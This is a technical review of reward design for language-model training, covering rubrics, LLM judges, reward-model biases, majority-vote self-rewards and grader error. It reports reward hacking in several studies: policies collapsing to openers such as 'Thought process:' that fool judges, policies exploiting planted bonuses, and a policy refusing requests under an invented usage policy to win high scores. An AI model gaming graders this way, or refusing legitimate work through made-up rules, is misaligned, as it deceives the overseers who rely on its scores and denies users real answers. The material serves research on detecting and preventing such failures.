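The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Yet the weight on sycophancy was positive for Google's Gemma 3 12B, close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A single weight is imperfect evidence of Gemma's preferences, because the fit can spread an effect across related items. A policy trained on the fitted reward would still have earned more reward for sycophancy. With an ordinary reward model, the developer would have had no labelled weight to inspect.

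Gaebler and colleagues replaced the weight with a penalty and trained new policies. They measured sycophancy by comparing a policy's ratings of the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models. Training had covered poems and mathematical solutions, and the gap also narrowed for written arguments, though it didn't disappear.

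Scoring sycophancy takes extra work because a model that agrees with the user might have given the same answer without seeing the user's opinion. The judge has to compare the response with new responses to the same prompt with the opinion removed, so every verdict requires generating more text.

Leaving something out of the rules can sometimes prevent a bias. Gaebler and colleagues added a preference for gender stereotypes to labels about job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and carried it over to film recommendations, while those trained with the rubric barely changed. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the reward could capture little of the stereotype.

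Adjustable weights also give more influence to the person who sets them. Gaebler and colleagues moved the policies across a political range about as wide as that of existing models by raising the reward for conservative arguments and lowering it for liberal ones, or the reverse. A higher weight on helpfulness made the policies more helpful and also more harmful. In both cases the developer could choose a position without collecting new preferences, and the quality of that choice depended on the developer's judgement.

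These experiments tested the reward less severely than reinforcement learning would. Gaebler and colleagues picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed set for each prompt and fine-tuned the model on it. The policy could not search for new responses that the judge would score wrongly, or exploit behaviour that none of the items cover.

Direct rules work best for behaviour that a developer can break into clear statements. Mu and colleagues expect them to be harder to apply to a task such as writing a good essay. Consistent with this, their largest judge was right 99.2% of the time about insulting language but only 82.9% of the time about whether a response was a complete and accurate answer, the proposition closest to overall quality. They suggest using rules for easily detected faults, such as slang in an essay, and leaving coherence to a reward model trained on human preferences.

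## Rubrics and judge models for open-ended tasks

A rule about refusals can cover thousands of requests, but what makes a good answer to a medical question depends on the question. For tasks like this, developers write a separate rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science. A language model wrote each rubric from a reference answer, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. Every criterion had to be self-contained, so that a judge could apply it without specialist knowledge. Each was labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake).

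Rubrics can also help on tasks that have a right answer, since a match with the reference can be one criterion among several. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning steps, which an answer checker does not assess.

### One medical question, four criteria

One of the training questions is about a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (a unit of chemical quantity), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction can cause complications.

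The table uses four of the rubric's seven criteria, slightly shortened, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave each label in training. The three responses are invented. Response A gives the right dose and explains it. Response B recommends the whole 780 mEq but warns that rapid correction is risky. Response C gives only the right dose.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
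| Essential: recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Important: explains why the first dose is only a partial correction | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |
| Optional: says that the blood values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | No | Yes | No |
| Pitfall: mentions the risks of rapid correction | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

The score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight, so A gets 2.6 / 2.9. (In the published dataset, a pitfall describes the mistake and has a negative weight. For training, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively, so a response earns points by avoiding one.)

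Response B recommends five times the reference dose but outscores C, which is short and correct. If A, B and C formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1.40, −0.56 and −0.84, so training would discourage C more than B. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum doesn't enforce this rule. To enforce it literally, a developer has to set the score to 0 whenever a response misses an essential criterion.

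The alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked best overall in the experiments. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune. With a single rating, the developer can't see which criteria produced the score.

### Who writes the criteria

To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

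| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A policy trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 3.9 points lower than one trained on rubrics written with them. Part of the loss depends on which model writes the rubrics. In a related test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references reached 34.2%, while those from five other models ranged from 31.1% to 32.7%.

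Smaller differences in these results are hard to interpret, because what appears to be the same setup, with rubrics written from references, scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another. The 1.1-point lead of model-written rubrics over human ones could therefore be chance. The weakest rubric's 0.3-point lead over a plain rating with a reference could also be chance, although Gunjal and colleagues describe it as significant.

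Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and removing the labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write weak pitfalls because they can't predict how a policy will fail.

A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's errors would have scored higher on the test too. The multiple-choice science benchmark GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem. The best rubric method's relative improvement over a plain rating was 7% there, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

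Other developers generate rubrics from preferences. *OpenRubrics* (2025) gives a model a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt and has it write criteria that explain the preference. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a judge that writes its own principles for each prompt, uses them to criticise the responses, and then scores the responses. This judge doesn't need a stored rubric, but the developer can't review its criteria before training.

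A rubric can also make a judge more useful than its accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi report that a judge with a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, yet produced better policies when used for training. One possible reason is that a benchmark tests the judge on a fixed set of responses, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and can learn to produce those that the judge scores too high. A checklist of specific requirements may be harder to exploit in this way than a general impression of quality.

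Rubrics also help small judges. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy using a 7-billion-parameter judge, a rubric raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the gain was only 0.1 points, so the benefit doesn't depend simply on the judge's size.

### Biases of reward models

Even with good criteria, the model that applies them has its own biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several in five reward models, including some of the best available. These models give a score directly, so the results may not apply to judges that follow a prompt.

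Reward models can be biased for or against long answers. Fein and colleagues took correct answers to school maths problems and had a model expand them from about 171 words to 477 without changing the result. The oldest reward model they tested scored the long versions higher. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

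All five models also rewarded confidence. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they preferred the one without the hedge, though a developer would want the opposite. The order of options in multiple-choice questions also mattered, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions.

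To measure sycophancy in reward models, Fein and colleagues took only questions that the models answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

Finally, a reward model might be biased toward text that resembles the output of a particular language model, such as Llama. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairings of reward model and language model. A policy from a favoured model family could therefore start with an advantage unrelated to quality.

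### What linear probes removed

A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and computes the score from that. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to each bias. For length, they averaged the states for long correct answers and subtracted the average for short ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p, and the correction removes it from any state h:

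corrected h = h − (p · h) p

For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the corrected state is (0, 4), so nothing recorded along p can affect the score.

The correction reduced the oldest model's length bias even on responses from a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the correlation between its rewards and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Removing the direction for hedging made all five models more tolerant of uncertainty when the answer was wrong, and they still preferred a direct answer when they ranked the options correctly. The position bias shrank in three models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst.

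Removing too much of a model's preference can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues also removed preferences for stated confidence levels, hoping that the levels a model preferred would then correlate better with correctness. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, although removing half as much left the second model's correlation unchanged.

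The method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other harm. They classed both sycophancy and sensitivity to model style as biases that resist a linear fix.

Their explanation is that such features are correlated with quality and with one another in the preference data. Citing another 2026 paper by Lamparth and others, they argue that removing a single feature tends to shift the bias to another. For example, if long answers in the data are also confident ones, a reward model that no longer favours length can still favour confidence, and the policy will learn to sound more confident. The newer models' bias against long answers is a related failure, but there the correction for length went too far. A developer who removes one bias should measure the others again.

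### Near-empty responses

Some judges also accept responses with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared each response with a reference answer and output yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting them. According to Gupta and Joshi, "Thought Process:" eventually made up 94% of the outputs.

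Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such responses to a range of judges. On a set of general questions, the Qwen judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, o1 3.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. On another set, o1's rate was 10.8%. GPT-4o accepted a single colon up to 35% of the time, depending on the questions.

If a judge accepts the opener 67% of the time, the policy gets more reward on average from the opener than from an honest attempt at any task it solves less than 67% of the time. At an acceptance rate of 0.5%, an honest attempt is almost always better. These judges are older, and newer ones may resist the same strings, but a policy in training may find strings that researchers haven't tried.

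Larger judges were often more vulnerable. Having the judge reason first or taking the majority of several verdicts didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped substantially.

Zhao and colleagues also trained more resistant judges. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten responses on most of the tests and remained accurate on normal answers, but they weren't used to train a policy.

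Gupta and Joshi describe another team that did test a hardened judge in training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on strings known to fool it prevented every such collapse, but another search found new strings that the hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

A rubric gives some protection, because an empty response can't mention a dose. But an empty response can still meet any criterion that only requires avoiding a fault. If the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric were "avoids recommending the full 780 mEq", an empty response would score 0.31. Developers can prevent this by awarding points for avoided faults only if the response also meets an essential criterion.

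### How soon a policy finds a bias

Most biases are less extreme than this, and in an ordinary run it is hard to tell whether a rising score reflects a bias or better answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted biases. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the sum of the rubric score and the bonus, and tracked the two separately.

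They tried each feature on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the policy began exploiting the bonus between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, probably because it rarely wrote blessings in response to instructions or used the required format in health answers.

The policy began exploiting a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. On the instruction-following data, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful responses than in failed ones, and the policy began exploiting them at step 116. Self-praise was more common in failed responses, and the policy didn't begin exploiting it until step 478. The pattern held across all six runs, though six is a small sample.

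After the start, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The required format was an exception because the policy often failed to produce it, succeeding only 66% of the time even when told to use it.

These bonuses were large and simple, so natural biases may take longer to find. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some of the affected policies showed little decline on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge rewarded the same features as the bonuses.

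### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that a judge should be harder to fool if it reasons before scoring. They used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then trained policies against those judges. On a fixed test set, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well.

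As training went on, policies trained with non-reasoning judges scored higher and higher with their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall. Giving these judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't solve the problem. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very well with both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b.

The responses showed that a policy based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B had learned to get high scores by refusing requests. It claimed that the request broke a usage policy, which it had made up, and added an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored these refusals highly even though Liu and colleagues had already added a rule to the judging prompt against responses that aim only for a high score. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the second version of Arena-Hard, which preferred the policy's responses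 to creative writing prompts over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash around 90% of the time.

Reasoning therefore protected the training judge from the simpler tricks, but the policy learned a trick that also worked on the stronger judge. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that training had gone well, though reading a few dozen responses would have exposed the problem.

The judges in this experiment gave each response a single score from 0 to 9. A refusal would probably score lower if the judges had to decide separately whether the response stated a dose and whether it explained a diagnosis. But separate verdicts can be wrong, and a policy can satisfy every criterion and still write a poor answer.

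### Wrong verdicts and wrong rubrics

A high rubric score can be misleading because the judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To find wrong verdicts, they gave the same responses and rubrics to three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). To find faults in the rubrics, they had the same three judges compare responses with and without the rubric.

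The work comes from a Scale AI team that included Gunjal. One of its two training judges was GPT-4o-mini, which *Rubrics as Rewards* also used. The other, gpt-oss-120b, was more accurate but considerably more expensive to run.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three reference judges rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

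The rising share might only mean that genuine improvements were running out. HealthBench scores are clearer evidence of harm. The score of the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while that of the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end.

Training also widened the gap between the judges. On responses from the starting model, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted two to four times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b. Over the training runs, it wrongly accepted about seven times as many.

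Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge credited a response that met only some of them. A judge would make this mistake if it marked "about 150 mEq over the first four hours" as met when the response gave the dose without the time. In 35%, the judge credited something the response did not state. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. Splitting compound criteria into single facts should reduce the first kind of mistake.

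The second comparison showed the limits of a better judge. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the reference judges preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the starting model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

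The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight was on things a response should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% was on avoiding faults or on whether the claims were true. Training raised the share of criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind, but the share for the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. In the bicarbonate example, a policy could raise its score by adding paragraphs on every related danger, and no criterion would penalise it for getting one wrong.

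Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they ran each setting only once. They checked the reference judges against human experts on individual criteria but not on overall preference, and a general dislike of long answers could explain part of the 78.4%, though it doesn't easily explain the rise in false claims.

A better judge still reduced the effect. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. But even in the best run, judges without the rubric preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time. Correcting the remaining decline would require a different rubric, with more weight on accuracy and brevity and new criteria for faults that appear during training. The weak pitfall criteria in Gunjal's experiments suggest that people may have to write these new criteria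 after reading the policy's responses.

### Why adding judges helps little

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces wrong verdicts only if the judges tend to err on different responses. With nine judges that each err on 20% of responses, the vote is wrong about 2% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if they all err on the same responses.

Real judges are closer to the second case than one might hope. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges together carry about as much information as two independent ones. The standard formula for averaging n votes whose errors have the same correlation ρ with one another gives the effective number of votes as:

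n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones, the correlation between them is about 0.44. At that correlation, no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.3 independent ones. Nine judges cost roughly nine times as much as one, but most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Cleverer ways of combining the judges' votes have had mixed results. The methods in one study closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent votes. A method in another study did better than majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the near-empty responses. Gupta and Joshi note that neither approach had been tested in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce responses that fool the whole panel. In Liu's experiment, the invented usage policies fooled judges that had played no part in training.

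A panel can still cancel errors specific to one judge, such as a preference for the style of its own model family. Two or three judges from different developers are probably enough for this. A panel won't correct a fault in the rubric, since every judge applies the same criteria.

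## Rewards without an external check

A panel of judges needs criteria and other models to apply them. A developer who has only a list of questions can instead compute the reward from the policy's own responses. The simplest way is a majority vote, which rewards the responses that give the most common answer to a question.

### Voting on the answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 responses to each question and treated the most frequent final answer as the reference answer. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 30 questions of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

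The method needs no labels, but it does not save compute. *TTRL* used only 32 of the 64 responses it sampled for the update, and *SelectTTRL* (2026) points out that sampling may be wasted on problems the model already solves reliably.

The gain is surprising because the vote was usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. To see how both can be true, suppose the correct answer is 12 and the policy writes 16 responses:

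| Answer | Responses | Reward given | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (most frequent) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thirteen different wrong answers | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The answer chosen by vote is wrong, but 13 of the 16 rewards (81%) are right, because the wrong answers are scattered and most of them are correctly denied a reward for not matching the chosen one. Real responses were about this scattered, with the starting model's most frequent answer making up only 16.6% of its responses.

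The 92% accuracy is only about five points higher than a grader would get by rejecting every response, which would be right about 87% of the time for a policy that solves 12.9% of the questions. The errors also occur where they do the most harm. In the example, GRPO reinforces both responses that gave the answer 7 and discourages the correct one.

So the policy must have learned from the questions where the vote was right, or learned something other than the answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for the second explanation. A policy trained on 32 problems, chosen so that almost every majority answer was wrong, still improved on two other benchmarks. Part of the improvement may come from shorter responses. When Zuo's team trained a smaller model on the easiest problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, its average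 response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 as its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the starting model may often have reached the limit before finishing.

Qwen2.5-Math may also have been trained on the older benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi think this casts doubt on all of the model's results on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Llama 3.1 8B gained less on AIME, from 4.6% to 10.0%, but its MATH-500 score rose from 48.6% to 63.7%.

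### Rewarding confidence

Voting requires short answers that a program can compare. A confidence reward needs only the probabilities the policy computes anyway. In *Learning to reason without external rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues use self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's distribution over the next token is from one that treats every token as equally likely:

self-certainty = average over the response's tokens of KL(uniform distribution, policy)

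With a vocabulary of four tokens, a policy that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

The choice of formula affects how the policy exploits it. One alternative multiplies the probabilities of the response's tokens, which favours short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a hundred-token response scores 0.00003. When He and colleagues trained a policy on this reward, its responses became too short. Two rewards based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, led the policy to pad its responses with repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly.

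### The probability of a reference answer

Two other methods, VeriFree and RLPR, use a reference answer but no checker. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability the policy then assigns to the reference answer.

VeriFree's reward is the probability that the policy, after its reasoning, writes the whole reference answer. If the reference is 1/2 and the policy would write exactly that 60% of the time, the reward is 0.6. A checker that required an exact match would give the same reward on average, provided there is only one correct way to write the answer. But if the policy would write 0.5 the other 40% of the time, all its answers would be right and the reward would still be 0.6. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly.

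RLPR averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. For a three-token reference with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08 and the average is 0.63, so one unlikely token lowers the reward less. On general questions, this reward ranked a good response above a bad one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one. The reward was still too low for correct paraphrases.

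Gupta and Joshi found that the same method gets different scores with a different evaluation grader, so these figures are hard to compare across papers.

### A reward model trained on web text

Ordinary text can also supply the comparisons for a reward model. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut mathematical web text into chunks and split each chunk into an opening and a continuation. They trained the reward model to score each opening's true continuation above the continuations of the other chunks in the batch, using the same formula as for human comparisons. A batch of 32 chunks gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons without any labels.

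Accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 rose by up to 16.1 points when the split could fall in the middle of a sentence, compared with 4.6 when it had to fall between sentences. Fan and colleagues think allowing splits within sentences made the comparisons harder, because more of the wrong continuations came from the same passage as the right one.

The reward model trained on web text raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy on MATH from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as one of two strong reward models trained on curated preferences. The same model before that training, with randomly initialised scoring, raised it to 39.9%, so 13.1 of the 15.2 points didn't depend on the web text. Other experiments have also found gains from random rewards. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the trained reward model added 1.4 points and the untrained one added 0.5.

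### Why self-generated rewards collapse

A web-text reward model at least stays fixed while the policy trains. Rewards based on the policy's own votes or confidence change as it trains, so an early mistake can reinforce itself.

He and colleagues, a team that included Zuo, worked out how this happens with voting. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer, and β the strength of the KL penalty. If the optimiser fully adapted the policy to one round of votes, the new share would be:

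p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct. With β = 1, a share of 30% would become 54%, then 76%, then 90%. Real updates move only part of the way each time, but they approach the same limit. On four test problems, the share rose from 11–22% at step 5 to more than 98% at step 50.

Training without an external check makes the policy more certain of what it already preferred, an effect He and colleagues call sharpening. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time with a confidence reward, its answers changed between right and wrong on only three.

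The proof assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes, which is too strict for training on many questions at once. In one of the *TTRL* experiments, the policy's average score ended more than 20 points above the starting model's majority-vote score. Some majority answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, probably because what the policy learned on one question helped on another.

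At larger scale, the gains didn't last. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting worked at least as well as training with the real answers. Later, accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

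The 16 responses in the earlier example show why the rewards get worse. Most of the rewards were right only because the wrong answers were scattered, and sharpening makes the responses converge on one answer. Once all 16 responses give the wrong answer 7, every reward is wrong. GRPO also has no differences in reward to learn from, so training on that question can't correct the error.

He et al. varied the temperature (the randomness of sampling), the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of responses for five kinds of self-generated reward. Tuning delayed the collapse, but training eventually deteriorated under nearly every setting, and the most stable setting they found for a longer run lasted about 1,000 steps. Sampling more responses to vote on each question brought the collapse sooner. With 32 responses per question the policy collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220, while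 with eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

The starting model mattered more. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's examples, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. He et al. call collapse inevitable, but the DeepSeek run doesn't show that it is. Across seven models, those that lasted longer before failing gained more from ordinary training with real answers, so a short run without labels can help a developer choose a starting model. Testing the seven models this way used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them all with real answers.

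Policies trained on only 32 or 128 problems also remained stable over 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. This fits the success of *TTRL* on 30 AIME questions. It also means that the method works best on small datasets, where it saves the fewest labels.

### Losses hidden by the average

Even a run that doesn't collapse can make the policy worse at many problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed each problem separately for three models on two benchmarks. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of the problems, and the model could solve all of these before training. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

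That comparison exaggerates the harm, because it doesn't count a problem as learned if the policy used to solve it occasionally and now solves it reliably. The harm also varied widely by model. On MATH-500, Llama 3.2 3B got worse at 53.8% of problems, Qwen2.5 7B at 13.8% and Qwen3 4B at 0.8%.

The Llama model's average score on MATH-500 nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had completely stopped solving every problem on which it got worse, the average could not have exceeded 46.2%. Either it still solved many of those problems some of the time, or the 52.1% was measured earlier in training. Either way, a developer who watched only the average would have missed the losses.

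Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, can warn of a drop in accuracy without reference answers. It is high while several answers compete and falls as the policy settles on one, before accuracy visibly drops. They used the flip rate to reduce the reward on unstable questions, give some credit to common minority answers and skip many updates on questions where a contested answer had become dominant. These changes cut the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

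But the flip rate also falls when the policy settles on the right answer. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most later versions of the method still rely on how often an answer appears. Such methods can delay a collapse, but Gupta and Joshi conclude that they can't correct a systematically wrong consensus.

### How much outside checking is enough

Correcting a wrong consensus requires information from outside the vote, though perhaps only a little. He et al. had the policy check its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Checking the arithmetic is far easier than finding a solution. The share of correct rewards dipped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the check, then recovered and stayed above half while real accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A base model succeeded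 with only one of two checking prompts, so the method depends on the policy being a competent judge.

A proof system gives a more independent check. Gupta and Joshi's method takes the majority answer among the responses and requires Lean to verify a proof of it. Across nine benchmarks, one model trained this way averaged 35.40, compared with 35.56 when trained with the real answers, and two other models also matched their counterparts. About one in six of the answers this pipeline accepted were wrong because of its translations into formal statements, so even an imperfect check was enough. The method also saves work because only the majority answer needs a proof.

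An even weaker check helped when it was used to weight votes. One team's tool-based verifier was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it accepted an answer. Giving accepted answers extra weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding rejected answers made results worse. In the earlier example, if the verifier accepted the single response of 12 and that response counted as three votes, 12 would beat 7 by three to two. Discarding is riskier because wrongly rejecting that response would remove the correct answer from the vote.

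Developers can also buy reference answers for some of the problems. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. For a set of 17,000 problems, 20% would be 3,400 answers. Random selection probably fails because many labels go to questions where the vote is already right, while most of the confident wrong answers remain.

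## How errors in the reward change what the model learns

How well a policy trains depends partly on how often the grader errs, but more on whether the policy can learn to cause the errors. The Lean pipeline trained a policy well despite many grading mistakes, while other policies were ruined when they found a single phrase that their graders would reward.

An error is random if the grader is equally likely to make it on any good response (a false negative) or on any bad one (a false positive). It is systematic if its likelihood depends on the task, such as one with a wrong reference answer, or on what the response contains, such as a certain notation or keyword. An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behavior that triggers it.

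### How much of the signal survives

Suppose a grader makes only random errors, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3. A good response scores 1 seven times out of ten, so it earns 0.7 on average. A bad response earns 0.1. With a perfect grader the averages would be 1 and 0, so the errors have shrunk the difference from 1 to 0.6. This difference is called J, or Youden's index:

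J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the full relation as:

average reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

Here that gives 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for a good response and 0.1 for a bad one. Every response receives the 0.1, so subtracting the group's average in GRPO removes it, and the model learns from the remaining 0.6 difference between good and bad responses.

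J can be low even when accuracy is high. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a grader that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its J is zero because it accepts wrong responses at the same rate as right ones.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the grader's errors change too. In a large group where half the responses are correct, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by 2 with a perfect grader and by 1.22 with this one. The second gap is 61% of the first, close to the expected 60%. If only a tenth of the responses are correct, the gap falls from 3.33 to 1.64, about half its size with a perfect grader.

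### What J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. They sort the responses to a task into good and bad ones and track p, the policy's probability of writing a bad one. In the simplest case, each update changes p by an amount proportional to:

−(J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, bad responses become rarer until they vanish. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. If J is negative, bad responses take over. The size of J affects only the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

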